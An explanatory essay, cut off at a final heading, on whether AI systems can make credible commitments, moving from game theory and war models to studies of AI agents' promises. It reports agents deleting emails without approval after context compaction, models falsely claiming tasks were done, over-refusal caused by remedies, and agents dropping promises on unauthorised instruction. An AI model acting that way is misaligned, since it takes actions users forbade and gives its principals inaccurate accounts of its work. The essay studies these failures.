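# Can advanced AI systems make credible commitments?

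## What a credible commitment is

A credible commitment is a pledge about future conduct that others have good reason to believe its maker will keep. Economists and political scientists have studied the idea since the 1950s, because ordinary bargains depend on it. A buyer pays in advance only if the seller seems likely to deliver, and a state disarms only if its rival seems likely to disarm too. Advanced AI systems that trade or negotiate for a principal (the person, company or system they act for) would also need to convince others that they will do what they promise. This would be hardest in a multipolar setting, where there are several powerful AI systems and none dominates the rest, because there might be no higher authority to enforce their commitments.

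### Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up some of his own options. The usual illustration is the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road, and whoever swerves first loses face. The best outcome for each driver is to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst is the crash that follows if neither does. Suppose one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other. He can no longer swerve, so the other driver can avoid a crash only by swerving himself.

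In the university lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) analyses a crisis between two states that has the same structure, and his payoffs also apply to the drivers. The first number in each cell is Driver 1's payoff, and the second is Driver 2's.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Driver 1 goes straight | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

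While both drivers have their steering wheels, neither knows who will swerve. Slantchev considers it reasonable to predict that each goes straight with probability 0.2. Against an opponent who does that, going straight yields 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 on average. Swerving yields 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0, which is also −0.2, so neither driver can do better by changing his strategy. If Driver 2 throws away his wheel first, he can no longer swerve. Driver 1 then gets −1 for swerving or −5 for going straight, so he swerves. Driver 2 gets 1 instead of the −0.2 he could have expected, so giving up an option has made him better off.

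For the manoeuvre to work, Slantchev writes, the loss of choice must be observable and irreversible. It must also come before the other side has done the same, because if both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, each gets a payoff of −5.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why an agreement can fail even when both sides would gain from it. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. A's payoff again comes first.

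| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets one point more by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 3 instead of 2, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. Cooperation is therefore a dominated action, meaning that another action does better against every choice the other player could make. The same holds for B, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them one driver swerves while the other goes straight, and the third is the random mixture described above.

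Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that both players already have complete information, so better understanding or communication would not help. Neither player can make a promise that will hold once the other has relied on it. If B has cooperated, A gains 1 by breaking a promise to cooperate too.

A commitment device is any arrangement that prevents or penalises going back on an undertaking. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "hard" devices, such as the discarded steering wheel, which take an action away, from "soft" ones, which change the incentives for taking it. Slantchev's examples of hard devices include Hernán Cortés beaching his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat. His soft examples include the euro, which makes leaving the monetary union extremely expensive. A soft device works only if the penalty is large enough. If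 A were fined 0.5 for betraying a cooperating partner, it would still get 2.5, more than the 2 it would get by cooperating. A fine of 1.5 would leave it with only 1.5, so it would do better to cooperate. A commitment is therefore binding when the agent cannot reverse it, or would lose more than it gained by doing so.

### Announcing, intending, being bound and being believed

People often say they have "committed" to something when they mean only that they have said they will do it. Committing involves four separate things, and each can occur without the next.

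An agent can announce a course of action without intending to follow it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every player, honest or not, wants the other to cooperate and so has a reason to say "I will cooperate". The statement therefore carries no information. Game theorists call such announcements cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and isn't bound by them. Threats can also be cheap talk. According to Slantchev, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the Americans that Soviet rockets would fly automatically in a military confrontation over Berlin. Khrushchev could have said this whether or not an automatic system existed.

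An agent can also intend what it announces and still be free to change its mind. During the Cold War, the United States declared that it would defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary. American leaders may well have meant it, but many Europeans and Americans doubted that a president would actually go to general war. The American troops in Europe were too few to win a land war, but in Slantchev's account they mattered because a Soviet invasion would have had to kill tens of thousands of them, after which an American response would have been nearly automatic.

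A binding arrangement does not by itself make others believe in the commitment. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday device that goes off if an atomic bomb explodes on its territory. The device binds the Soviets to retaliate, but it deters nobody because they have not told the Americans about it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system, Perimeter, as a credible commitment to retaliate. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer act. But Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, remarks that the Soviet authorities hardly mentioned their automated system to outsiders. If so, it is doubtful that the commitment was credible, because American planners could not have taken into account a device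 they did not know about.

Disclosing a constraint does not always solve this problem. Slantchev considers a president who tells a foreign leader that Congress will reject a proposed treaty. A leader used to totalitarian government may refuse to believe that a legislature can seriously constrain a president. The constraint is real, but because the leader discounts it, it may cause the deadlock that the president hoped to avoid.

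People can also believe a commitment that isn't binding. The New Statesman mentions feigned drunkenness as a tactic in chicken. A driver who feigns it well enough may fool his opponent and get the same result as one who has thrown away his steering wheel, even though he can still swerve. This is why a credible commitment must give others *good reason* to believe it, since a commitment accepted on false grounds stops working once they examine those grounds.

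### Two definitions

Hammond and colleagues give the usual two-part definition. An actor makes a commitment by binding itself to a course of action, so that going back on it would be impossible or bring significant costs. The commitment is credible when other actors believe that the actor will follow through. The drunken bluffer fails the first part and the owner of the secret doomsday device fails the second. To bind the actor, the "significant costs" must exceed what it would gain by breaking the commitment, so even a large penalty may not be enough.

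Leskelä, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, uses a broader notion. She defines "commitment ability" as an agent's ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself, or its genuine intentions. The agent need not be bound. She uses a separate term, "commitment mechanisms", for ways of tying oneself more firmly to an action, and her example is the driver's steering wheel.

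Her definition allows for uncertainty, because the model that others acquire may be probabilistic. Suppose that B must move first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that A has promised to cooperate if B does. If B thinks A will keep the promise with probability *p*, and expects A to defect if B defects, then B's expected payoff is 2*p* from cooperating and 1 from defecting. B should therefore cooperate whenever *p* is above one half. In the game of chicken set out above, Driver 1 should swerve if he thinks the chance that Driver 2 will go straight is above one fifth. How confident others must be in a commitment before they act on it depends on the payoffs, and they seldom need to be certain.

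Under the wider notion, an agent that fully intends to defect, and can show others that it does, has excellent commitment ability, though the word "commitment" obscures this. Such an agent will get no cooperation, because being known helps an agent only if others want to rely on something in its intentions.

Leskelä points out a gap in her definition. An agent might convey its intentions accurately but knowingly leave out facts about its surroundings, including processes it started earlier that now run separately from it. For example, a system could truthfully show that it has no plan to attack a rival without mentioning an independent program it released a week before. She does not try to close the gap by requiring full disclosure, which she considers impossibly strict because even tiny differences between two agents' beliefs could matter, and nobody could list them all in advance. She also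 allows an agent's model of itself to be wrong, as long as the errors are too small to disturb the bargaining. A sincere system that misjudges what it will do can therefore satisfy her definition and still not do what others relied on it to do.

### Conditions and parties

The driver who discards his steering wheel commits unconditionally to going straight, that is, whatever the other driver does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional commitment to cooperate would leave a player worse off. If A removes its own option to defect, B gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so B defects. A then gets 0, instead of the 1 it would have got without the commitment.

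Suppose A instead binds itself to cooperate if and only if B cooperates. B now chooses between a payoff of 2, when both cooperate, and 1, when both defect, so it prefers to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues use this example to show that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the dilemma where an unconditional one is not. Threats and promises are also conditional commitments. Slantchev defines a threat as a pledge to penalize an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to benefit an opponent who complies. The temptation to renege on a promise comes when it succeeds, because its maker then has to provide the reward. With a threat, the temptation comes when the opponent defies it and its maker has to take on the burden of carrying it out.

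Conditional commitments are more powerful than unconditional ones, but also more complex. A driver can commit to going straight without knowing anything about the other driver. An agent that will cooperate only with a cooperator must find out what the other has done or will do, and must have committed to the right response in each case. Dafoe and colleagues judge that a single agent will typically find such commitments much harder to construct than unconditional ones. Software may make them easier. Hammond and colleagues suggest that an autonomous AI agent could itself serve as a commitment device, carrying out instructions with complicated conditions. They add that an AI system might credibly promise to erase private information that someone reveals to it, which no human negotiator can do because people cannot forget at will.

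Commitments also differ in how many parties have to agree to them. An agent can make a unilateral commitment alone, as when a large firm adopts a technical standard and others plan around it. A multilateral commitment takes effect only when several parties consent. The standard example is a legal contract. Unilateral commitments can also combine into a multilateral one if each is conditional on the others. Dafoe and colleagues cite the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which each participating American state pledges to award its presidential electors to the winner of the national vote if enough other states make the same pledge. Once enough states have pledged, the condition is met and the pledges together amount to a joint agreement.

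### What a credible commitment needs

The driver without a steering wheel makes all this look easy. His car will go straight without any effort from him, he cannot change his mind, and his opponent can see exactly which car is coming and what a car with no steering will do. An AI system that gives an undertaking to another AI system can take none of this for granted. The requirements are these:

1. The agent can perform. When the time comes it has the tools, the resources and the competence to do what it undertook. Hammond and colleagues note that others may distrust an actor because of its incompetence as well as its incentives.
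2. The agent will not reverse its choice, even when the other side has already done its part and breaking the promise would pay.
3. Others can tell which system they face. Those who deploy an agent may claim to be running one kind while in fact running another.
4. Others can predict what that system will do. Knowing precisely which program is running is of little use to someone who cannot work out how it will behave.
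5. Or something outside the agent, such as a court or a third party holding a deposit, enforces performance.

Outside enforcement can replace some of the other requirements. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are sure to be fined 1.5 for defecting, cooperation becomes the better choice for each, whatever the other does. A then needs no settled disposition to keep promises, and B needs to know little about A's inner workings except that A responds to fines. Enforcement only partly replaces proof of identity. A deposit paid in advance can compensate B whoever A turns out to be, but fining A afterward requires someone to find it. Enforcement also cannot give A the ability to do what it promised, although a deposit may cover B's loss. B must still have good reason to believe that the enforcer will act.

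## Why feasibility comes before consequences

Two papers from the Center on Long-Term Risk raised the question of whether AI systems can make credible commitments to one another. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) set out a research agenda on preventing conflict between AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In the section on credibility, Clifton suggests that such systems might be fairly transparent to each other, able to modify themselves, or able to build sophisticated commitment devices, but also asks how AI might make credibility harder to achieve. Evolution gave people signals of intent, such as visible anger, and AI systems have nothing equivalent. Their credibility probably also depends on how well others can interpret them, so Clifton asks whether systems that are becoming more opaque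 would have an incentive to commit early, while their overseers still understand them.

In a paper from the same year, Leskelä focuses on whether and how AI systems could make credible commitments "in the first place", and leaves most of the consequences to later work. The paper covers commitments between AI systems, not those they might make to humans.

### The argument for asking about feasibility first

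What agents do in a multipolar setting depends on which commitments they can make. A threat game from Clifton's agenda illustrates this. A threatener makes a demand. If the target gives in, the target loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Suppose the threatener can also drop the threat without losing anything. Once the target has refused, the threatener would lose 2 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so it would drop it. The target foresees this and refuses. But if the threatener has visibly bound itself to punish a refusal, the target has to choose between losing 5 and losing 10, so it gives in, even though both agents' payoffs are the same as before.

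Whether a commitment can be made credible also depends on the type of commitment and on the two agents involved. Threats and agreements, for example, may need different commitment devices. A state can show that it is ready to fight by mobilising troops that would be hard to recall, but it may have no similar way to show that it will hold back in ten years. Leskelä observes that lending an expensive camera to a sibling seems safer than lending it to a stranger, because siblings will keep dealing with each other. She expects similar differences among AI systems, depending on their location, architecture, history, values and willingness to cooperate. Two copies of the same model might understand each other well but struggle to understand a system from another developer.

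If this is right, conclusions that assume unlimited commitment, or none, may not apply to a world in which some agents can make some commitments to some others. Clifton describes a way for two agents to avoid a disastrous exchange of threats over a prize. Each commits to punish the other only for refusing a particular split, rather than for refusing to give up the whole prize. This requires devices that can express that condition, so a system that could bind itself only to a crude threat could not use the method. Clifton acknowledges that it also fails if the agents use different rules to choose the split. At the other extreme, the forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies a theory of war in which rivals cannot bind themselves to a settlement, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. How far that risk would fall if they could bind themselves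 depends on how the theory works.

### A rising power that cannot promise restraint

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what prevents rational states from reaching one. He argued that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. He also argued that a state may later have an incentive to break the settlement, and no higher authority can make it keep its word.

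A numerical example illustrates his model of preventive war. States A and B dispute a territory that yields 10 a year. Each year counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, so the whole stream is worth 100. A war would cost each side 10 and give the winner the territory for good. A is growing stronger, so its probability of winning a war is 0.3 this year and 0.7 from next year onwards.

If they fight now, B can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, and A can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Fighting wastes 20, so both would do better under an agreement that gave B 65 and A 35. But by next year A will be strong enough to demand 80. B could then expect only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from a war, so it would have to accept the 20 that A left it. The most A can offer B today is this year's entire yield of 10. Next year's 20 is worth 18 today, so B attacks because peace is worth 28 to it and war is worth 60.

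Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because of the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Better information would not prevent the war, because A and B already agree on every figure. They could avoid it if A could bind itself now to leave B its 65.

Powell (2006) shows more generally, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more from one period to the next than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, the value of fighting to A rises from 20 now to 60 next year, or 54 in today's terms. That shift of 34 exceeds the surplus of 20. Even if A demanded no more next year than the 60 it could then get by fighting, B would be left with 40, which is worth 36 today. Adding this year's 10 gives B 46, which is still less than the 60 it could get by fighting now.

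The same condition applies to some other causes of war. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is killed cannot retaliate. Powell treats such first-strike advantages as shifts in power, since a state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. He also argues that disputes over a prize that cannot be divided are really commitment problems. The rivals could avoid fighting by holding a lottery with the same odds as a war, but the loser might fight anyway. Clifton imagines countries using a trusted war simulator for such a lottery. An advanced AI system might be able to calculate the odds, but that would not make the loser accept the result.

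Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He is more cautious about first-strike advantages, because he finds that even in July 1914 leaders did not reason that one side would attack regardless of any agreement, and they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then.

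Fearon notes that a rising state may also be able to reassure its rival by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, much as states in the classical balance of power allowed their rivals compensating gains. In the example, A could give away enough to lower its future chance of winning to about 0.34. B would then have no reason to attack, and A could expect about 40 instead of the 20 it would get from a war. B would not have to trust a promise, as long as it could see the transfer and A could not undo it.

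If the balance of power shifted faster between AI systems than between states, Powell's condition would be easier to meet, and the systems' ability to bind themselves would matter more. Hammond and colleagues apply both accounts to AI agents and warn that pressure to defect in high-stakes situations could lead to conflict even if most agents are reliable day to day. Commitment would not remove every cause of war, because private information can also lead rational states to fight. The models also assume rational agents, and Clifton cautions that AI systems may instead follow a messy set of rules of thumb.

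### What credibility is worth

In ordinary business there is less at stake, and agents will use a commitment device only if it costs less than it brings in. Suppose B has promised to share its data with A, and A must decide whether to invest in a joint product before it knows whether B will keep the promise. If A invests and B breaks the promise, B withholds the data and takes the product. If A doesn't invest, it still earns a little more with B's data than without it.

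| | B honours its promise | B betrays it |
|---|---|---|
| A invests | 10, 10 | 0, 14 |
| A does not invest | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

B does better by betraying, whatever A does. A expects this and does not invest, so each gets 4 and their joint payoff is 8.

Suppose A thinks B will honour the promise with probability *p*. Investing gives A 10*p* on average, and not investing gives 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 2*p*. Investing is better when 10*p* is greater than 4 + 2*p*, so *p* must be above one half.

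If B's promise were fully credible, A would invest and each would get 10. Their joint payoff would rise from 8 to 20, so proof that B will keep its promise is worth at most 12 to them together. But each would gain only 6, so if a proof cost 8, B would not pay for it alone, although both would gain by splitting the cost. A proof that left A only 80 per cent sure that B would keep its promise would be worth less, because A could then expect 8 from investing, a gain of 4 instead of 6.

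A might also investigate B on its own initiative. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies agents that can give up some of their payoff to simulate another agent and learn what it will do. If A always checked, B would always keep its promise, but then A would have no reason to keep giving up payoff to check. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) describes an equilibrium for a trust game in which the investor sometimes checks and otherwise trusts without checking, while the other player sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects. Both players do better than they would without simulation, though not as well as they would if neither had an incentive to cheat.

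The same reasoning applies to A and B. If A must give up 1 unit of payoff for each check, there is an equilibrium in which A checks 40 per cent of the time and B keeps its promise 75 per cent of the time. A then gets 7.5 on average and B gets 10, although mutual distrust, with 4 each, is still an equilibrium. Checking helps A most when it thinks B is equally likely to honour or betray, and even then it raises A's expected payoff only from 5 to 7. A would therefore give up at most 2 to check B, while B would give up as much as 6 to prove in advance that it will keep its promise. According to the 2024 paper, an agent that wants to be trusted might similarly make itself easier to understand or subsidise simulations of itself.

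### Three tests for a way of committing

Leskelä looks for three properties in any approach to commitment. It should be economically viable, meaning that its costs compare well with what the agents could otherwise do with their resources. It should have "general programmability", meaning that it can express a wide range of commitments and contracts. And it should depend little on any particular AI design, or at least suit the designs that developers are likely to build.

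Throwing away a steering wheel is easy and works for any driver, but it can express only one commitment. Agents that read each other's source code could in principle make elaborate conditional agreements, but only if they can tell from the code how the others will behave. Leskelä finds no approach that obviously has all three properties, but this does not mean that commitment is impossible. She chose the tests because general approaches are more useful for predicting a future whose details are unclear, and she accepts that narrow commitments can also be very influential. A device that could only express a promise of restraint would fail her test of generality, but it would be enough to prevent the war between A and B.

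### Two objections

One objection is that researchers can study the consequences of a commitment before anyone knows whether agents can make it. Game theorists have long done this, and Clifton's agenda includes questions about both the strategic effects of commitment and how to achieve it. Such work can also show which commitment devices are worth building. Clifton notes that the law typically does not let people make a threat credible by asking to be locked up if they fail to carry it out, and asks how much would change if anyone could commit to anything. Leaving such questions until the technology exists may be risky, because early engineering choices could determine how transparent AI systems can later be to one another.

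This objection refutes the claim that research on feasibility must come first in time. The calculation for A and B is correct whether or not any real system could make B's promise credible. But predicting that real systems will cooperate requires showing that they can make such a promise without giving up too much. A rough answer is enough, because A should invest at any probability above one half and needs to know only whether the probability for B is above that. Similarly, Clifton argues that if the stakes are high enough, agents with commitment devices still face a game like chicken when they are unsure whether their opponents have such devices too.

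The other objection is that feasibility itself depends on consequences. Agents will adopt a commitment device only if they expect to gain enough from it. Leskelä herself concludes that in many cases feasibility seems to depend on whether the surplus from cooperation would justify a great deal of collective effort. She also suggests that AI systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent if they expected this to bring more trade. On this view, nobody can list the possible commitments before working out their effects, because the effects help determine which commitments are possible.

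The objection is right about which devices agents will build. If a proof of B's good faith cost 13, A and B would not buy it, but they might if the venture were ten times as large. One can still ask what a device would guarantee and cost without knowing who will want it. A large surplus can pay for research but cannot ensure its success. It also does not settle who pays. If B builds an expensive proof because A has promised to cover half the cost, B needs a reason to believe that promise too.

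Feasibility and consequences therefore have to be studied together. Feasibility comes first only in forecasting, because a prediction that powerful AI systems will trade peacefully, or that they will fight, needs evidence about which commitments those particular systems could make to each other and what they would have to give up to make them.

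## Whether an AI system can carry out what it promises

B's promise to share its data is of no use to A if B has stopped running by the time the data is due, or never had a tool for sending it. This is true even if B was sincere and had every reason to keep its word. People also fail to keep promises because they fall ill or run out of money, but it is usually clear who made the promise and whether that person still exists. Both can be unclear when an AI system makes the promise.

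### Who makes the promise

Most current AI agents consist of a language model, which is a neural network that generates text, and software that carries out the actions specified in that text. When such an agent writes "I will send the data on Friday", "I" could refer to at least four things.

| Possible promisor | What it consists of | What it can lose before Friday |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The numbers that training sets in the network, which determine its behaviour on a given input | Their values, if the developer retrains the model; any computer that runs them, if the developer retires it |
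| One running instance | A single process and the conversation it is handling | Its record of the promise; its existence, when the process ends |
| The deployment | The weights together with instructions, tools, stored memory and credentials | Any of these parts, if the operator changes it |
| The company | The organisation that operates the deployment | Its money, or its control over the system |

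Philosophers disagree about which of these a user is talking to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. A service may switch models mid-conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at greater length. Chalmers thinks the same individual continues after the switch, whereas *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends the view that a new model means a new individual. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) argues that nobody has to choose, because users and models can legitimately shift between senses of "I".

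A does have to choose, because it needs to know what must still exist on Friday for the data to arrive. The weights cannot send anything by themselves, and the instance that made the promise may have ended by then. The deployment has the tools and the stored memory, so it is usually the part that has to last. But it cannot be held responsible for a failure. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal personhood and any standing it has comes from a person or organisation behind it.

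The agent's view of what "I" means may also affect what it does. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained versions of five models, each to identify with its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short questions and answers that described what it was but expressed no wish or intention. Hao and Ho then asked each model whether another deployment, identical to its own, was itself. The untrained models answered yes in fewer than 1 per cent of their responses. The versions trained to identify with their weights answered yes in 70 per cent, and those trained to identify with a running instance never did.

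Hao and Ho did not test promises, and their scenarios were hypothetical. Still, if a modest amount of training can change whether a model regards a copy as itself, it might also change whether a copy treats the original's promises as its own. A could not tell from B's promise which kind of training B had received.

### What can change before the promise falls due

The agent may lose its record of the promise. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When an agent's record of its work outgrows the window, the software replaces it with a summary or a selection. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that anything this "compaction" leaves out does not reach the model later in the session.

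*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested whether an agent still follows a standing instruction after its record is compacted. The agent had to review an email inbox and suggest deletions, but delete nothing until the user told it to. Once its record passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the software compacted it, and the agent received a message such as "continue" that did not authorise any deletion. The researchers repeated this with 20 random seeds and five versions of the message. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 per cent of sessions.

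Something similar seems to have happened outside the laboratory. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records a report by Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, that an agent tried to delete her emails in February 2026 although she had told it to seek approval first. She had to shut it down from the computer running it. Yue's own diagnosis, given in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, is that her large inbox triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction.

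Even a summary that includes the promise may make it look like another model's. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the text that OpenAI's coding tool Codex places before its summaries. This text tells the model that "another language model" started the work, although a model with the same weights may have started it.

The operator can also change the agent's instructions, tools or credentials without changing the weights. Otsuka and colleagues describe all of these as mutable. If the operator withdraws B's access to the database, B can no longer send the data, even if it remembers the promise.

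Retraining changes a model's weights, and under one definition that Hao and Ho used, a model with different weights is a different individual. A doesn't need such a strict definition, because it only wants the data, which a retrained B might still send. But if A trusted B because it had tested the old weights, it would have to test the new ones.

Copying an AI system can also make its promises harder to keep, because the copies have to coordinate. Suppose a system has promised to spend no more than $100 on a joint project, and its operator then makes a second copy. Each copy could spend $80 and believe that it had kept the promise, although together they would have spent $160. If the promise is to deliver something, each copy might leave the job to the other.

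Finally, the developer can retire the model. On June 5, 2026, the AI company Anthropic notified developers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the retirement date on its own platforms was August 5, and requests to a retired model fail. Suppose B had run on Claude Opus 4.1 and had promised in May to send A new data every week until December. From August 5, it could not have sent the data unless its operator had moved it to another model. Claude Opus 4.8, the replacement Anthropic recommended, could have used B's files and tools, but A would have had to find out whether it behaved the same way.

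### When a promise is feasible

Some promises fail even though nothing changes, because the agent could never have kept them. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give a formal test for this. They write a commitment as a list of six elements:

*c* = ⟨*x*, *y*, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

The debtor *x* owes the creditor *y* the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases *x*. In B's promise, *x* is B and *y* is A. φ might be that A has invested, and α is sending the data. δ could be the 24 hours after the investment, and ρ could be a message from A saying it no longer needs the data.

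Whether B can perform depends on its tools and on whether it can act after its current turn, schedule later actions or respond to events, keep memory between sessions, and create obligations for other people. A turn is everything an agent does between receiving a message and handing back control. The commitment is feasible if some sequence of steps open to B would carry out α when φ holds, within δ. Otherwise it is an empty commitment. Anyone who knows B's configuration can check this when B makes the promise.

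Tang and colleagues distinguish three types of failure:

- A capability failure means that the agent has no means of doing the action, for example if B has no tool for sending files.
- A temporal failure means that the agent will not be running at the right time. B might have the tool but no way of starting up again when A invests.
- An agentive failure means that someone else has to act and the agent cannot assign them the task. B might promise that "our data team" will send the files without being able to contact that team.

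Feasibility is a weak condition because it requires only that B could do what it promised. Even if B has a scheduler, it still has to schedule the task. Tang and colleagues call a promise "anchored" if the agent calls a suitable tool in the same turn, and "unanchored" if it only says that it will act.

### How often models make empty commitments

To measure this, Tang and colleagues collected 293 requests that invite a promise, such as a request for a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow. They gave these to four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a response as a failure if it contained an empty or unanchored commitment or falsely claimed that an action was already done. The next table gives the failure rates in the five setups when the models acted as a general assistant and the instructions did not explain what would persist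 after the turn.

| Setup | Responses that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a document search | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and memory between sessions | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass tasks to human staff | 23.7% |

When the models had no tools, 37.2 per cent of their responses contained an empty commitment and 8.7 per cent falsely claimed to have done something. Each added tool mainly removed the type of failure it addressed. Temporal failures made up 54.8 per cent of promises without tools, but only 0.2 per cent with a scheduler. Models with a scheduler still promised to send emails or to remember things in later sessions, which they could not do.

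GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model that Tang and colleagues tested separately, failed in 4.4 per cent of responses when it had no tools. It usually replied that it could not do what the user asked. The comparison is imperfect because Tang and colleagues also used GPT-6.1 Sol to grade all the responses, including its own, and ran it with different settings. With a scheduler, it left 1.2 per cent of its promises unanchored. Tang and colleagues conclude that the problem persists in frontier models, but the evidence is weak because the confidence interval for the 1.2 per cent figure runs from 0 to 4 per cent.

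The figure of 45.9 per cent may be too high. Tang and colleagues compared the automatic labels with 400 human ones and found that the checker sometimes labelled an honest refusal or a clarifying question as an empty commitment. If every such disagreement counted as a success, the rate would still be at least 31.5 per cent. Empty commitments were much rarer in ordinary use. In a sample of chat logs from 2023 and 2024, the checker flagged only 2.7 per 1,000 replies, because few users had asked for anything to happen later. Most of those were false alarms, either promises inside a story or email that the user had asked for or remarks about what the assistant would do next in the same reply.

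Tang and colleagues also tried three remedies. They told the model the facts about its runtime, gave it a "capability card" with rules about when to call a tool and when to decline, or ran the checker on each reply and had the model rewrite any flagged replies. A remedy can make a model refuse things it could have done, which they call over-refusal. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

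| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The models could not over-refuse in the setup without tools, because they could not have done anything the users asked for. With memory instead of a scheduler, checking and rewriting raised over-refusal by 5 points. Rewriting replaces an unreliable promise with an honest statement, so A would at least know not to invest, but it leaves the agent's tool calls unchanged and does not get the task done.

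These were single requests from people to assistants, with simulated tools. Negotiations between AI systems would be longer and have higher stakes, but B still couldn't keep its promise to A if it had no way of running again when the data was due.

### Who may release an agent from its promise

An agent that can carry out a promise also needs to keep track of whether it still should. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which shares most of its authors with *Empty Commitments*, examined agents that serve a whole team. Suppose an agent has promised Alice that it will book a room once her agenda is final. If a colleague then says "don't book it", the agent should not simply obey. Only Alice, someone she has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the agent from its promise. A manager who outranks Alice has no such power by default.

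The study used 1,440 scripted episodes in which the agent had already made its promise. The researchers varied who cancelled it and how, whether the operator had stated a policy on cancellation, and how long the agent had to wait. They reported results for 1,080 of the episodes and used the rest to develop the test. Without a stated policy, the six models made these errors:

| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Acted after a valid release | Dropped a promise on the word of a colleague or bot without authority |
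|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 53% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 32% | 61% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% | 64% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

Part of the first column comes from one type of task whose request left out necessary text, so some models asked for the text instead of acting. Llama's high figure in the last column mostly reflects promises it would have dropped anyway. Qwen3.5-9B would acknowledge a cancellation and then carry out the promise a few turns later. Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol rarely did this, but when a colleague told them directly to cancel, they dropped the promise in 89 and 83 per cent of runs respectively. Anyone who could post in the channel could therefore often have undone a promise made to Alice. The colleagues had no hostile intent, so the study does not measure how well the models would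 resist a rival who wanted the promise broken.

A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel raised the share of fully correct responses from 35 to 63 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B and from 50 to 81 per cent for gpt-6.1-sol. It did little to stop the smaller models from acting on promises that the creditor had released, because they lost track of the cancellation. Wei and colleagues therefore gave five of the models a ledger in which to record each promise and any change in its status. The ledger cut Qwen3.5-9B's rate of acting after a valid release from 67 to 6 per cent. But in 42 to 85 per cent of the relevant runs without the policy, the models also recorded cancellations by people who had no authority to make them. Combining the policy and the ledger worked best, raising gpt-6-luna's share of fully correct runs from 49 per cent with the policy alone to 83 per cent.

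### Promises that cover many occasions

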